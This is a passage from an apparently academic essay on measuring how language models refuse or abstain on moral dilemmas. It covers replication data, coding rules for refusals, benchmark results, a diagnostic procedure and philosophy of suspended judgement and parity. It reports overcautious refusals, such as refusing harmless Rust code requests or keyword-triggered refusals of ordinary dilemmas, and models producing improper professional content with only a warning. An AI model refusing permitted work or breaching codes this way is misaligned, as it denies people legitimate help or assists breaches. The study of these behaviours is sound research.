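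Johannes Himmelreich repeated the experiment in March 2026 and published the results as *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* The replication used the same version of GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and two reasoning models, o3-mini and o3, in place of o1-mini, which OpenAI had retired. Each model received the original trolley prompt 1,000 times. Of GPT-4o's replies, 30.3 per cent were yes, 20.7 per cent were no, and the other 49 per cent gave no verdict. GPT-4o-mini doesn't reason before replying, yet 99.2 per cent of its replies were yes, which counts against the idea that reasoning produces utilitarian answers.

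A second experiment sent each model 100 requests in each of four wordings:

- The original prompt.
- The same prompt with "No or Yes" in place of "Yes or No".
- A full description of the situation in place of the problem's name, still ending in "Should I pull the lever?"
- The problem's name, followed by "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?"

The table shows how often each model said yes to pulling the lever. Figures in brackets are non-answers, where these exceed 5 per cent.

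| Model | Original | Reversed order | Described | Permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% (69%) | 14% (72%) | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o3 | 86% (14%) | 94% (6%) | 94% (6%) | 97% |

Himmelreich concludes that GPT-4o had no moral objection to pulling the lever. On this reading, asking for personal advice triggered safety refusals, which lowered the share of yes answers. Reasoning made the models' answers more consistent across wordings, but not more utilitarian.

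The results show clearly that one prompt isn't enough, but they only partly support the explanation. The described version also asks for advice, with the same "Should I", and GPT-4o answered it every time, so asking for advice can't be sufficient to cause the refusals. GPT-4o may refuse when an advice question is combined with a dilemma that the prompt names but doesn't describe. Some of its non-answers were questions about which version of the problem the user meant.

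Refusals also don't explain why GPT-4o so often said no. The share of yes answers is a product of two quantities:

share of yes in all replies = coverage × share of yes among verdicts

With the original wording in the second experiment, GPT-4o's coverage was 31 per cent, and 14 of its 31 verdicts (45 per cent) were yes. If it had answered every time in the same proportions, it would have said yes 45 per cent of the time, not 100. Similarly, in the data from Pfeffer and colleagues, excluding non-answers only narrows the gap between GPT-4o and o1-mini from 58 points to 43, with GPT-4o saying yes in 57 per cent of its verdicts and o1-mini in all of them.

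Results from two other wordings suggest that the phrasing changed GPT-4o's verdicts as well as how often it gave one. When asked "Should you pull the lever?", it gave no verdict for only 3 per cent of requests, but answered no to 59 per cent. When the options were "Yes, don't pull the lever" and "No, pull the lever", 44 per cent of its replies gave no verdict, but 55 of the 56 verdicts favoured pulling it. GPT-4o-mini chose "yes" in 91 per cent of replies to that version, reversing its usual verdict, so much of its perfect score in the table may be due to a tendency to choose "yes".

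### When refusals hide a disagreement

In the footbridge dilemma, the refusals had the opposite effect. Each cell gives the percentages of yes, no and non-answers, in that order. "Yes" means pushing the person.

| Model | Original | Reversed order | Described | Permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 / 97 / 3 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7 / 93 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 92 / 8 / 0 |
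| o3-mini | 2 / 12 / 86 | 2 / 46 / 52 | 71 / 29 / 0 | 53 / 47 / 0 |
| o3 | 5 / 40 / 55 | 6 / 66 / 28 | 43 / 27 / 30 | 9 / 88 / 3 |

With the original wording, o3-mini gave 14 verdicts, 12 of them against pushing. Excluding non-answers, a verdict from o3-mini matched one from GPT-4o about 86 per cent of the time. When the prompt described the dilemma, o3-mini always answered, and the match rate fell to 29 per cent. On the trolley dilemma, the same change of wording raised the match rate from 45 to 100 per cent. Getting a model to answer can therefore remove an apparent disagreement or expose a real one.

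GPT-4o-mini almost never said that the user should push, but it called pushing permissible in 92 per cent of replies. As in the hospital dilemma, the two answers are compatible. Researchers who replace "should" with "permissible" to avoid refusals are asking a different moral question, so they need to compare the models on each question separately.

o3's answers are harder to defend by the same logic. Anything that should be done is also permissible, so a coherent respondent would say yes to "permissible" at least as often as to "should". Even with refusals excluded, o3's verdicts varied with the prompt. When the prompt described the dilemma and asked "should", 61 per cent favoured pushing, but only 9 per cent did when it named the dilemma and asked "permissible".

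The models in this replication were all OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, and they had to answer yes or no. Himmelreich also did not preregister the analysis. The rates shouldn't be used to describe current models, but the reversals are large enough to show what can go wrong.

### How the coding rule changes the refusal rate

Himmelreich sorted GPT-4o's replies under two sets of rules, which differ over replies that apologise and then discuss the dilemma. The strict rules count these as refusals, and the original study's rules count them as other non-answers.

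| Study and classifier | Refusals | Other non-answers |
|---|---|---|
| Replication, strict | 43.6% | 5.4% |
| Replication, original style | 13.7% | 35.3% |
| Pfeffer and colleagues | 1.7% | 26.1% |

The choice of rule doesn't change coverage, but it can distort comparisons between studies. Someone who compared the strict figure with the original study's figure would see a rise from 1.7 to 43.6 per cent, mostly because of the change of rule. The disputed replies are non-verdicts under the codebook in the previous section.

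Automatic detection can also favour one model over another for trivial reasons. The software searched for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, but o3 writes a curly one. The mismatch affected 134 of o3's replies and none of GPT-4o's until the software converted the punctuation.

### Refusals that change with the date or settings

GPT-4o's refusals also changed between two sessions with the same prompt and model version. On 5 March, the share of yes answers stayed between 30.0 and 30.4 per cent in each quarter of the session. On 14 March, it was 14 per cent, and non-answers had risen from 49 to 69 per cent. The later session had only 100 replies, but sampling error alone would rarely produce a difference that large. Himmelreich suspects a change in the systems that OpenAI runs around the model. OpenAI returns a system fingerprint with each reply, a code that identifies the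 server configuration, but the replication did not save it, so nobody can check.

Whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered Huang's two vet dilemmas depended on its reasoning settings. Huang asked the model for ratings of these dilemmas 480 times per configuration. With reasoning off or at low effort, it refused between 471 and 479 of the requests. With a reasoning budget of 8,000 tokens, it refused none, even though Huang collected those replies in the same period.

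Longer deliberation is an unlikely explanation, because the configuration with the 8,000-token budget used a median of only seven reasoning tokens across the experiment. Merely requesting the budget seems to have changed how the model or the provider's systems handled the question.

Refusals also varied by date. Sonnet 4.6 began refusing these dilemmas between two of Huang's data collections, although its model name stayed the same. If researchers counted refusals as mismatches on all 20 dilemmas, two configurations of the same model could lose up to ten percentage points of agreement without differing on any moral question.

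The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every veterinary request, whether Huang reversed the question by changing a single verb or replaced it with a complete new one. Refusals made up only 4.3 per cent of replies across the experiment, but they were overwhelmingly on these two dilemmas, where some models gave almost no answers.

The flagged replies did not all have the same cause. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had 121, and the model itself wrote 118 of them, usually engaging with the dilemma but declining to answer a moral question on a numerical scale. Asking that model for a verdict in words might well get an answer. When a provider blocks a reply, the block doesn't show whether this would work.

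### Refusals that disappear when a label is hidden

Refusals can also depend on how a prompt presents people. *Moral Safety in LLMs* tests whether models treat people differently when the prompt states their gender and ethnicity than when the model must work them out. The direct version lists four people with labels such as "man, Asian", and the disguised version gives the same facts as a logic puzzle with only one solution.

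Gemma-2-9B left almost all of the direct yes/no questions unanswered here, as mentioned in the first section. Those questions asked whether one of the four people could be, for example, a friend who bullies students, so the model had to judge whether to suspect a person rather than choose between two actions. The figures below show the percentage of requests without a usable answer.

| Model and question | Labels stated | Easy puzzle | Medium puzzle | Hard puzzle |
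|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, could this be the person? | 99.2 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B, which action? | 12.4 | 7.2 | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| Command-R7B, which action? | 91.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, which action? | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.8 | 9.4 |

Gemma and Command-R7B, a small model from Cohere, appear to have reacted to the open labels, since the dilemmas and the people stayed the same. Command-R7B matters more for moral comparison because it failed to answer the question about which action to take, so a study that used only the direct version would have almost no verdicts from it.

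Besides changing how visible the labels are, the puzzle makes the prompt longer and gives the model a separate problem to solve. The missing answers also include unreadable replies. Sonnet 4.6 had more missing answers on harder puzzles, which suggests that it sometimes failed to finish the task in the required form. The large drops for the other two models are good evidence that presentation matters, but they don't prove that every missing answer was a safety refusal.

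Disguising a cue can also change the verdicts. When the hardest puzzle replaced the labels, the share of decisions that turned against the described person rose by an average of 4.4 percentage points across 13 models, excluding Command-R7B. In a control experiment, much of the effect in the smaller open models was attributable to the extra reasoning. Researchers who use a disguise to get past refusals should therefore apply it to every model, including those that already answer the direct version.

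### A shared ordering with different thresholds

Two models may decline different numbers of questions because they object to different things, or because one is more cautious about the same things. *TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to tell these causes apart. It pairs each request that would breach a clause of a professional code with a harmless request set in the same situation. For example, one breaching request asks for a client statement that combines items the code requires an accountant to list separately. The codes are in Russian and cover 15 professions.

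Fourteen models or model configurations responded to 279 of the improper requests and their twins. The share of improper requests they safely refused, supplying none of the improper content, ranged from 0.7 per cent to Claude Sonnet 5's 66.3 per cent. The 11 configurations that complied most made 274 safe refusals in total, and in 251 of those cases (92 per cent) Sonnet 5 had also refused the request. If their refusals had been unrelated to Sonnet 5's, the expected overlap would have been about 66 per cent.

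The models therefore largely agreed on which requests most deserved a refusal, but differed in how many they refused. No model refused more than eight of the 279 harmless twins, so general caution about the topics doesn't explain the difference.

The same check works for dilemmas. Suppose one model declines 10 out of 100 and another declines 40. If the two sets were unrelated, the second model would decline about four of the first model's 10. If it declines all 10, the models probably rank the dilemmas similarly but have different thresholds for declining, so the difference in how many they answer is weak evidence of a difference in values. If it declines only one or two of them, the models are avoiding different topics, and the researcher should look at what those topics have in common.

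This is only an analogy, because a model that drafts an improper document takes part in a breach, whereas a model that answers a dilemma gives a judgement, and models may order the two differently. Even models that share an ordering might give different verdicts if they answered.

Anichkov and colleagues also found that reasoning can make a model refuse less. With reasoning on, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B refused 16 of 69 requests, down from 35, and Qwen3.6-27B refused 19 of 70, down from 38. Of the 44 requests that the two models stopped refusing, they produced the improper content with a warning in 21, helped without breaching the code in 19, and produced the improper content without comment in four. The 21 warnings suggest that the models still detected the problem but had a higher threshold for refusing. A third model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, showed no clear change in how often it respected the codes.

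Warnings were generally a poor sign of restraint. Of 551 replies that warned without refusing, 400 still contained the improper content. Researchers who group warnings with refusals would overstate how often such models decline.

### Refusal styles and developers' rules

Models from different developers refuse in different ways, which can distort a comparison if the coding recognises only some of them. Zhang and colleagues classified the refusals of 12 models from 2024 and 2025, using the requests on which the models diverged most. OpenAI's o3 refused directly far more often than the others. Claude models tended to refuse more softly and give at least some explanation, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fully complied with fewer than 10 per cent of the requests. A search for "I can't help with that" would therefore catch o3's refusals more reliably than Claude's.

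These rates come from requests chosen because models disagreed about them, so they exaggerate how much the models differ in ordinary use. The style of refusal also varied by topic. OpenAI's models gave more flat refusals to requests involving chemical risks, and Claude Opus 4 gave more to requests about biology because of its additional filter. Larger models did not always judge requests better. When a user asked for code with "unsafe" types, a normal feature of the programming language Rust, the larger models refused while smaller versions correctly treated the request as harmless.

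Some non-answers follow from rules that developers publish, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The 2025 text that Zhang and colleagues examined includes the principles "assume an objective point of view" and "don't have an agenda". A model that explains both sides of assisted dying without choosing could be following these principles. Under the same text, models should also present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum and treat no topic as off limits. Refusing to discuss assisted dying at all would seem to break that last rule.

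The rules don't settle every case. When a user asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one OpenAI model stressed fairness and another stressed the market. Zhang and colleagues judged that both had departed from the objective point of view. They had three models check 5,000 replies against the Model Spec, and any two of them agreed in only 68 to 77 per cent of cases, often because they read the same principle differently. A researcher therefore can't assume that a non-verdict follows from the rules just because they include one on neutrality.

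Anthropic's constitution has a similar role for Claude. A study that compares the two companies' models should quote what each document says about contested moral questions and give the date of the version in force during testing, since developers can revise them. If one document requires more reticence than the other, researchers should expect a gap in coverage between the models even if their verdicts never differ.

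To test whether a model has a rule against giving personal opinions, a researcher could ask it what it thinks the hospital should do and, in a separate conversation, what a hospital ethics committee should decide. If the model answers only the second question, it is probably avoiding personal opinions and not the topic. The researcher should still record the committee's verdict in a separate column, because a model may attribute a view to a committee that it wouldn't otherwise give.

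### A diagnostic procedure

The following steps apply to any dilemma on which at least one model has declined.

1. **Resample.** Send the identical request at least 30 times. A model that declines 10 per cent of the time will show no refusals in five runs about 59 per cent of the time, but in only 4 per cent of cases over 30 runs. Repeat some of the requests on another day, because a single session can look stable and still be unrepresentative.
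2. **Reword.** Change one feature at a time, such as describing the situation in full, reversing the options, or replacing a request for advice with a question about the act. Treat "should" and "permissible" as separate questions. Add an easy question on the same subject as a control. If the model also declines to say whether a vet should treat an injured dog, the subject is the likely trigger, not the moral difficulty.
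3. **Separate provider blocks from the model's own text.** Save the complete response, including any status code or refusal flag, and not only the words. Count blocks in their own column.
4. **Record the conditions.** Log the exact model version, the date, the temperature, any system prompt and the server fingerprint if there is one. For reasoning models, log both the requested setting and the number of reasoning tokens used.
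5. **Repeat old items when the version changes.** Keep a fixed set of dilemmas, including some that the old version declined, and run both versions on the same day. This has to happen before the provider retires the old one. The trolley replication could not test o1-mini again, so only its GPT-4o results allow a direct comparison with the original.

The results then fall into a few patterns, which call for different conclusions.

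| Result | Conclusion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The models agree once both answer | They differed in refusal or in reaction to the wording | GPT-4o and o3-mini on the trolley |
| Both answer nearly always, and still differ when reworded | A moral difference is likely | GPT-4o and o3-mini on the footbridge, described or "permissible" |
| The model answers, but the wording changes its verdict | It has no settled verdict | o3 on the footbridge |
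| Refusals stop when only the settings change | The refusal says little about the model's values | Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the vet dilemmas |
| The model declines every version | Its verdict is unknown | Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the vet dilemmas |

Running 30 repetitions of four wordings on 100 dilemmas takes 12,000 requests per model. If the models declined only ten of the dilemmas, testing just those ten takes 1,200. The researcher should also test a random sample of the dilemmas that every model answered, since a change of wording can alter those verdicts too.

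## Whether withholding a verdict can be a moral position

Some models decline a dilemma however the researcher words it, so their verdict, if they have one, is unknown. People who decline to judge may be hiding a judgement, but they may also have concluded that they don't know, that neither option is better, or that it isn't their place to say. If a model's abstention can reflect a similar conclusion, treating it as missing data loses a finding. But some abstentions may come from a safety filter, so a researcher who counts every abstention as a moral position may misread some models.

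Philosophers have studied several grounds for withholding a verdict. These grounds justify different replies, some of which are themselves verdicts.

### Suspending judgement

Friedman (2013), in *Suspended Judgment*, argues that suspending judgement means taking an attitude, not just lacking a belief. Most people have no belief about whether Charles de Gaulle walked along the Seine on 24 July 1967, but they haven't suspended judgement about it, because the question never occurred to them.

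Thinking about a question isn't enough to suspend judgement on it either. Friedman imagines two readers who wonder whether her mother sat on a jury in 1970. One sees that he has no evidence and settles on not knowing. The other starts to work it out, but the plumber arrives and he forgets the question. Neither has a belief about the answer, but only the first has suspended judgement.

Another of Friedman's examples resembles a refusal triggered by a keyword. Someone terrified of spiders may refuse to form any belief about whether they see well. She does this deliberately and for a reason, but she isn't agnostic about spider eyesight, because she is avoiding the thought and isn't concerned with which answer is true. Similarly, a model that declines every question containing the word "euthanasia" doesn't take a neutral stance on any of them by doing so.

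Friedman also points out that an agnostic may lean towards one answer without having decided that it is true. A model that answers "I don't know" and then picks the same option nine times out of ten when forced to choose is therefore not contradicting itself. However, someone who thinks a question has no true answer is not agnostic about it, because that is already a view on the question. For example, a person may hold that there is no fact about whether a borderline tall man is tall.

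Philosophers disagree about what suspending judgment is. Friedman's 2013 paper leaves open what kind of attitude it is, but her later work treats it as a basic attitude towards a question. *Friedman on suspended judgment* (2020) criticises that theory and proposes one based on belief. Flamini (2024) argues that what we call suspension is a mental act, which doesn't require neutrality and is compatible with believing an answer. A sincere "I don't know" shows that the speaker is undecided on Friedman's account, but on Flamini's the speaker may have set a belief aside. A coder would record an abstention in either case, but shouldn't infer from it that there is no underlying view.

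### When neither option is better

Suppose a town receives a bequest that can pay for either a hospice or a music school. A councillor compares them carefully and judges that neither is the better choice. Then she learns that the hospice would have a slightly nicer garden than she thought. If the two projects had been equally good, the garden would make the hospice the better choice. But she may reasonably still think that neither is better.

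Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. It has four premises:

1. Neither the hospice nor the school is better than the other.
2. The hospice with the nicer garden is better than the original hospice.
3. The hospice with the nicer garden is not better than the school.
4. If the original hospice and the school were equally good, anything better than that hospice would also be better than the school.

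Together, the second and fourth premises imply that if the projects were equally good, the improved hospice would be better than the school. By the third premise, it is not better, so the projects are not equally good. Since neither project is better than the other, none of the three usual relations ("better", "worse" and "equally good") holds between them.

One explanation is that the projects are incomparable, so that no relation of value holds between them. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, instead proposes a fourth relation, in which the options may be "on a par". According to *Parity and Comparability*, she argues that the usual relations fail, that the options are nevertheless comparable, and that vagueness doesn't explain the result.

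The second part depends on Chang's "chaining argument". The hospice is clearly better than a dreadful music school with one teacher and a broken piano, so the two are comparable. A series of tiny improvements, each in a single respect, could make that school as good as the one the town could build. If no tiny improvement can make two comparable things incomparable, then the hospice is comparable with the final school too.

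Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument exploits vagueness. The argument resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to destroy the heap, although removing enough grains does. "Comparable" may be vague in the same way, so a series of harmless-looking steps could end in incomparability. Elson acknowledges that Chang anticipated the problem, but argues that her defence covers only one of the two ways vagueness could undermine the argument. If Elson is right, parity loses its main support against incomparability. The conclusion that the options aren't equal still stands, because it doesn't rely on the chain.

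A more basic objection is that the councillor may not know which project is better. If the school is better by an unknown amount, a nicer garden may still be worse than the school. Defenders can reply with examples of personal taste. I may know exactly how a coffee and a tea taste to me, like neither one more, and still not prefer the coffee after a slight improvement. Ignorance is an unlikely explanation there. Vagueness is harder to rule out, because "better" may be too imprecise to give a definite answer about which drink is better.

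If a model still abstains after a small improvement to one option, that is evidence against "equal", but it doesn't show which of the other explanations is correct. Overlapping ratings, such as 4 to 8 for the hospice and 5 to 7 for the school, don't show this either. They could look like parity, but Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that ranges of value can't represent parity.

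Suppose a model is asked whether a town should build a hospice or some other project. The answer "neither is better, and they aren't equal" is a verdict on how the options compare, because it contradicts the view that the hospice is better. It doesn't tell the town which project to build, but if the projects are on a par, the council can reasonably choose either.

### When every option wrongs someone

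Bernard Williams, in his 1965 essay *Ethical consistency*, compared moral conflicts with conflicts between beliefs and between desires. If someone discovers that two of her beliefs contradict each other, at least one is false and she should give it up. If she has two obligations and can fulfil only one, the other may still hold, and she may rightly regret breaking it or owe somebody an apology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams*, a later paper of his draws the same contrast, holding that rationality requires us to see conflicts of belief, but not ethical conflicts, as ultimately eliminable.

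The difficulty is that such conflicts seem to lead to a contradiction. Suppose a doctor ought to treat one patient and ought to treat another, but cannot treat both. Two common principles create the problem:

- If you ought to do A and you ought to do B, you ought to do both (the agglomeration rule).
- If you ought to do something, you can do it.

The first principle implies that the doctor ought to treat both patients, and the second implies that she can. Williams avoided the contradiction by rejecting the agglomeration rule. In *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, Beirlaen (2011) defends Williams's description of moral conflict but considers this solution too crude, because it blocks every use of the rule. A nurse who ought to check on two patients tonight, and has time for both, surely ought to check on both.

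Ruth Barcan Marcus (1980), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency*, argued that a morality can contain dilemmas without contradicting itself. She defined a set of rules as consistent if there is a possible world in which everyone can obey all of them. "Keep your promises" is consistent in this sense, even though a cancelled train may leave someone with two promises she can't both keep. Hamblin, in *Quandaries and the Logic of Rules*, describes a different kind of case, a car park where one sign requires drivers to leave their keys in the car and another requires them to remove the ignition key. Nobody who parks there can obey both signs, so the conflict comes from the rules rather than from bad luck.

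Other philosophers deny that genuine dilemmas exist. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) points out that a person who does the right thing in the circumstances may owe someone an apology without having done wrong. It also doesn't count a choice between equally needy people as a dilemma when none of them has a special claim to help, since failing to give someone a benefit isn't always wrong. By this standard, the kidney questions discussed earlier are hard choices but not necessarily dilemmas.

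Fives (2024) argues that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a reason that has been defeated. One possible reply is that a person let down by a broken promise still has a complaint, even if the promise-breaker had a good excuse. This explains the regret, but critics can accept it and still deny that the promise-breaker acted wrongly.

Even a genuine dilemma doesn't excuse anyone from choosing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* discusses *Sophie's Choice*, in which a guard tells a mother to choose which of her two children will live and says both will die if she refuses. She has a compelling reason to choose, even if either choice wrongs a child.

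### Holding a view and keeping it back

An adviser may reach a verdict and decide not to share it. A genetic counsellor may keep quiet about what she would do because the decision belongs to the couple. A mediator may keep quiet because he would lose one party's trust if he took sides. These reasons concern the adviser's role, not which option is right. Developers' rules on neutrality may give a model a similar role.

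A model's influence is another reason for it to withhold a verdict. Suppose a million people ask the same model about the same kind of dilemma, and its opinion changes 2 per cent of their decisions. If the model is wrong, it moves all 20,000 of those decisions in the wrong direction. A thousand human advisers might change just as many, but they would disagree among themselves, so some of their mistakes would cancel out.

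But withholding a verdict has consequences on the same scale. If one option is clearly worse, 20,000 people may make a mistake that the model could have prevented. The argument from influence is therefore strongest when the model's judgement is poorly supported or the decision is personal, and it is not a reason to withhold relevant facts.

Reticence also differs from suspending judgement on moral grounds. Friedman mentions someone who thinks it corrupt to hold any beliefs about Middle East politics and so remains agnostic. That person has no opinion to withhold, whereas the counsellor does. Both take a moral position on forming or sharing opinions, not on the dilemma itself.

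### Which answer each ground supports

| Ground | Answer it supports | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| The options have the same value | "They are equal." | Verdict on how they compare |
| The options are on a par or incomparable | "Neither is better, and they aren't equal." | Verdict on how they compare |
| Each option wrongs someone | "Both are wrong." | Verdict on each act |
| The evidence or arguments don't settle the question | "I do not know." | Abstention |
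| The adviser's role or influence | "I will not say." | Abstention, counted separately |

Only the first three answers rule out other views about the dilemma, so when two models both answer "I do not know", their responses do not express a shared opinion about the hospital or the patient.

Short replies can hide these differences. In a later paper, Friedman describes suspended judgement informally as the "maybe", "I don't know" or "I can't say" option. A chatbot's "I can't say" may also mean that its instructions forbid an answer. Researchers can use the follow-up question suggested earlier to ask which is meant.

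### Judging, advising and acting

The most practical objection to abstention is that time may run out, in which case not choosing has the same effects as one of the options. As Hamblin notes, doing nothing counts as doing something. If the hospital is still deliberating when the patient can no longer be saved, the result is the same as if it had decided to respect her refusal.

Berker (2018) claims that action has no counterpart to suspended judgement. Meylan disagrees in *What do we do when we suspend judgement*, because a person can refrain from acting as well as from judging. Berker's claim seems more convincing in the hospital case, since refraining from treatment is itself one of the two courses of action. Meylan's view of refraining as a third option is more plausible when someone can step aside and leave the decision to another person.

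The objection shows that a hospital can't avoid the consequences of inaction, but not that everyone must have a verdict. Three questions about the same dilemma can have different answers:

| Question | A consistent set of replies |
|---|---|
| Judging: which act is right? | "I don't know whether overriding her refusal would be right." |
| Advising: what should the doctors do now? | "Find out whether she understands the consequences, and stabilise her only if waiting would kill her." |
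| Acting: what do you do if you must decide this minute? | "Treat her, because she can refuse further treatment later but can't come back from the dead." |

The replies are invented, and another person could prefer not to treat her. Suspending judgement about which act is right doesn't settle what to do. A person who is unsure may choose the course that is easiest to reverse, or follow a fair procedure. Researchers should therefore ask the three questions separately and record the replies in separate columns. Otherwise a model that answers "treat her" as an emergency measure seems to contradict one that says it doesn't know whether treatment is right.

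The harm a wrong verdict could do may also affect whether someone should judge at all. Meylan observes that if suspending judgment is a mental action, such harm naturally counts as a reason for it. So it might be reasonable for a model to abstain more often when lives are at stake. But waiting has drawbacks too, and a model that mentions only the risk of a wrong verdict leaves them out.

Abstention can also mislead by making unequal reasons look balanced. Suppose the patient is lucid, has refused treatment for years and faces a small risk. A reply that lists three points on each side and declines to choose suggests that the case is close when it isn't. Defenders of neutrality can answer that a fair reply doesn't have to give each side equal space and can state that the reasons for respecting her refusal are much stronger. But that is practically a verdict, so neutrality and accuracy conflict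 most when a case is one-sided.

Finally, a judge who abstains from habit tells us little. Suppose half of the dilemmas in a study are hard. One model abstains on 60 per cent of the hard ones and 5 per cent of the easy ones. When it abstains, the probability that the dilemma is hard rises from 50 per cent to

0.60 / (0.60 + 0.05) = 92 per cent

Another model abstains on 90 per cent of both kinds of dilemma. Its abstention leaves the probability of each kind at 50 per cent, so the researcher learns nothing about the dilemma from it. A person could defend this habit on principle, for example by arguing that software should never give moral advice. That would be a position on the role of software, and the researcher would learn it from the first few replies.

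### Four tests for a considered abstention

These grounds lead to different predictions about when a model should abstain, and the suggested tests below are based on them. The tests work best together, because a simple refusal rule can pass one or two by accident.

If a model gives reasons specific to the case when it withholds a verdict, that is some evidence that it is taking a moral position. "She refused an hour after a head injury, and nobody has checked whether she understood" applies to very few dilemmas, while "People have different views on this sensitive issue" applies to almost any. To measure how specific the reasons are, a researcher can collect the model's reasons for abstaining on ten dilemmas, remove the names and obvious subject words, and ask coders to match each reason to its dilemma. If the coders do hardly any better than guessing, which would give about one correct match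 in ten, the reasons are generic. Specific reasons are still weak evidence on their own, because a model can write plausible reasons for a refusal that had another cause.

One test of an abstention is whether it survives rewording. This test uses the reworded dilemma and easy control question described in the previous section, with the suspected trigger, such as "euthanasia", removed from the dilemma and included in the easy question. A considered abstention should persist in the reworded dilemma without spreading to the easy question. A keyword refusal should disappear from the dilemma and appear on the easy question. A refusal that disappears when only a reasoning setting changes, as in the vet dilemmas, also fails this test.

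The explanations make different predictions about whether withholding a verdict becomes rarer when one option improves. The table uses the town's choice again, first with a slightly better hospice and then with one that would help ten times as many people.

| Reason for abstaining | Slightly better hospice | Much better hospice |
|---|---|---|
| Equal value | Chooses the hospice | Chooses the hospice |
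| On a par | Still abstains | Probably chooses the hospice |
| Incomparable | Still abstains | May still abstain |
| Doesn't know which is better | Usually still abstains | Usually chooses the hospice |
| Won't give an opinion | Still abstains | Still abstains |
| Keyword triggers a refusal | Still abstains | Still abstains |

Persistent abstention isn't always a failure, because it is also expected when the options are incomparable. To tell incomparability from a fixed refusal, the researcher can again use a pair in which one option is better on every relevant point, such as two hospices that differ only in their gardens. If the model still abstains, incomparability can't be the reason.

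Parity and ignorance produce the same pattern in the table, but extra information can help to distinguish them. If a model withholds a verdict because it lacks information about which project is better, it should be able to name facts that would help, and should sometimes reach a verdict when given them. There is no reason to expect more facts to settle the question for a model that treats the options as on a par.

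**Does the model treat mirrored cases alike?** Suppose an employee leaks documents about her company's secret donations to a left-wing party. The mirrored case is identical except that the party is right-wing. If a model abstains in 27 of 30 runs on one version and 24 of 30 on the other, chance could explain the difference. If it abstains in 27 and 9, the party's politics are affecting how often it abstains. The swap must leave the morally relevant facts unchanged. Swapping the doctor and the patient in a case about refusing treatment, for instance, would also change who has the authority to refuse.

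A refusal triggered by a keyword often passes this last test, because the keyword appears in both versions. It will probably fail the tests of reasons and rewording, and the model will probably still abstain when the researcher compares the two hospices. An adviser who is reticent on principle may also abstain there, so the researcher should check whether the model can explain the policy and apply it to other questions of the same kind.

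### Abstention in a study of self-assessment

*Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how stable models' moral abstentions are. The researchers wanted to know whether models can predict their own failures, so they let six models abstain from difficult tasks in several fields. The moral task had 43 two-option comparisons with an answer key, on subjects such as harm, fairness and authority.

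In one condition the models had to answer, and in another they could reply "ABSTAIN" instead. In the remaining conditions they first rated their confidence, the effort they would need, their ability to solve the task, or all three. The table shows the results for the moral task as percentages.

| Model | Abstained, no self-rating | Abstained after rating ability | Correct when forced to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
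| GPT-5.2 mini | 0 | 0 | 44.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.6 | 81.4 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.2 | 16.3 | 58.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.1 | 41.9 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning | 11.6 | 9.3 | 46.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.6 | 0 | 48.8 |

Bhattacharyya and colleagues remark that models abstained a good deal on the moral task even though they were more accurate on it than on the science and maths tasks. Those two tasks used extremely hard exam questions, and the six models got between 2.4 and 22.8 per cent of them right. Five of the models did better on the moral task, but Claude did worse on it than on the other two.

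The higher accuracy is also weak evidence of moral skill. Guessing on 43 two-option questions will usually get between 35 and 65 per cent right, and all five other models scored in that range. If the answer key is sound, these models had good reason to abstain.

Claude's score of one correct answer out of 43 is far lower than guessing would be expected to produce. Claude may have consistently disagreed with the answer key, or its answers may not have been parsed correctly. The score alone doesn't show which, so it isn't evidence that Claude judges moral questions badly.

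Letting the models abstain did little to filter out their wrong answers. Without a self-rating, DeepSeek was right on 66.7 per cent of the questions it chose to answer, compared with 58.1 per cent when it had to answer all of them. But that is only 14 correct answers out of 21, and the lower rate would have given about 12. Gemini's accuracy fell slightly, from 58.1 to 55.6 per cent.

Gemini abstained on 58.1 per cent of the moral items but on only 0.9 per cent of a set of factual questions designed to expose invented answers, so its abstention on moral questions wasn't just general caution. GPT-5.2 mini did the reverse, abstaining on 53.2 per cent of the factual questions and none of the moral ones. Something about the moral task made Gemini abstain, but the experiment doesn't show whether it was the subject, the format or the difficulty.

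The clearest result is that abstention rates depended heavily on the instructions. When the prompt didn't ask the models to rate their ability, DeepSeek abstained on 22 of the 43 items and Claude on five. When it asked for that rating first, DeepSeek abstained on seven and Claude on 35. The moral questions were the same, so a researcher who used only one of these prompts could have called either model the more cautious moral judge, depending on which one they used.

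The self-rating does more than reword the question, because thinking about one's ability can be a good reason to change one's mind. But if it only helped the models recognise hard questions, it is odd that it moved Claude and DeepSeek so far in opposite directions. Their abstentions therefore look unstable.

The other tests don't apply to this experiment because the models gave no reasons for abstaining, and the study didn't improve one option or mirror the cases. The models were also asked whether they could solve the task "correctly", which implies that a correct answer exists. That wording fits abstaining out of uncertainty better than abstaining because both options seem permissible or because giving an opinion seems inappropriate.

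### What passing the tests would not show

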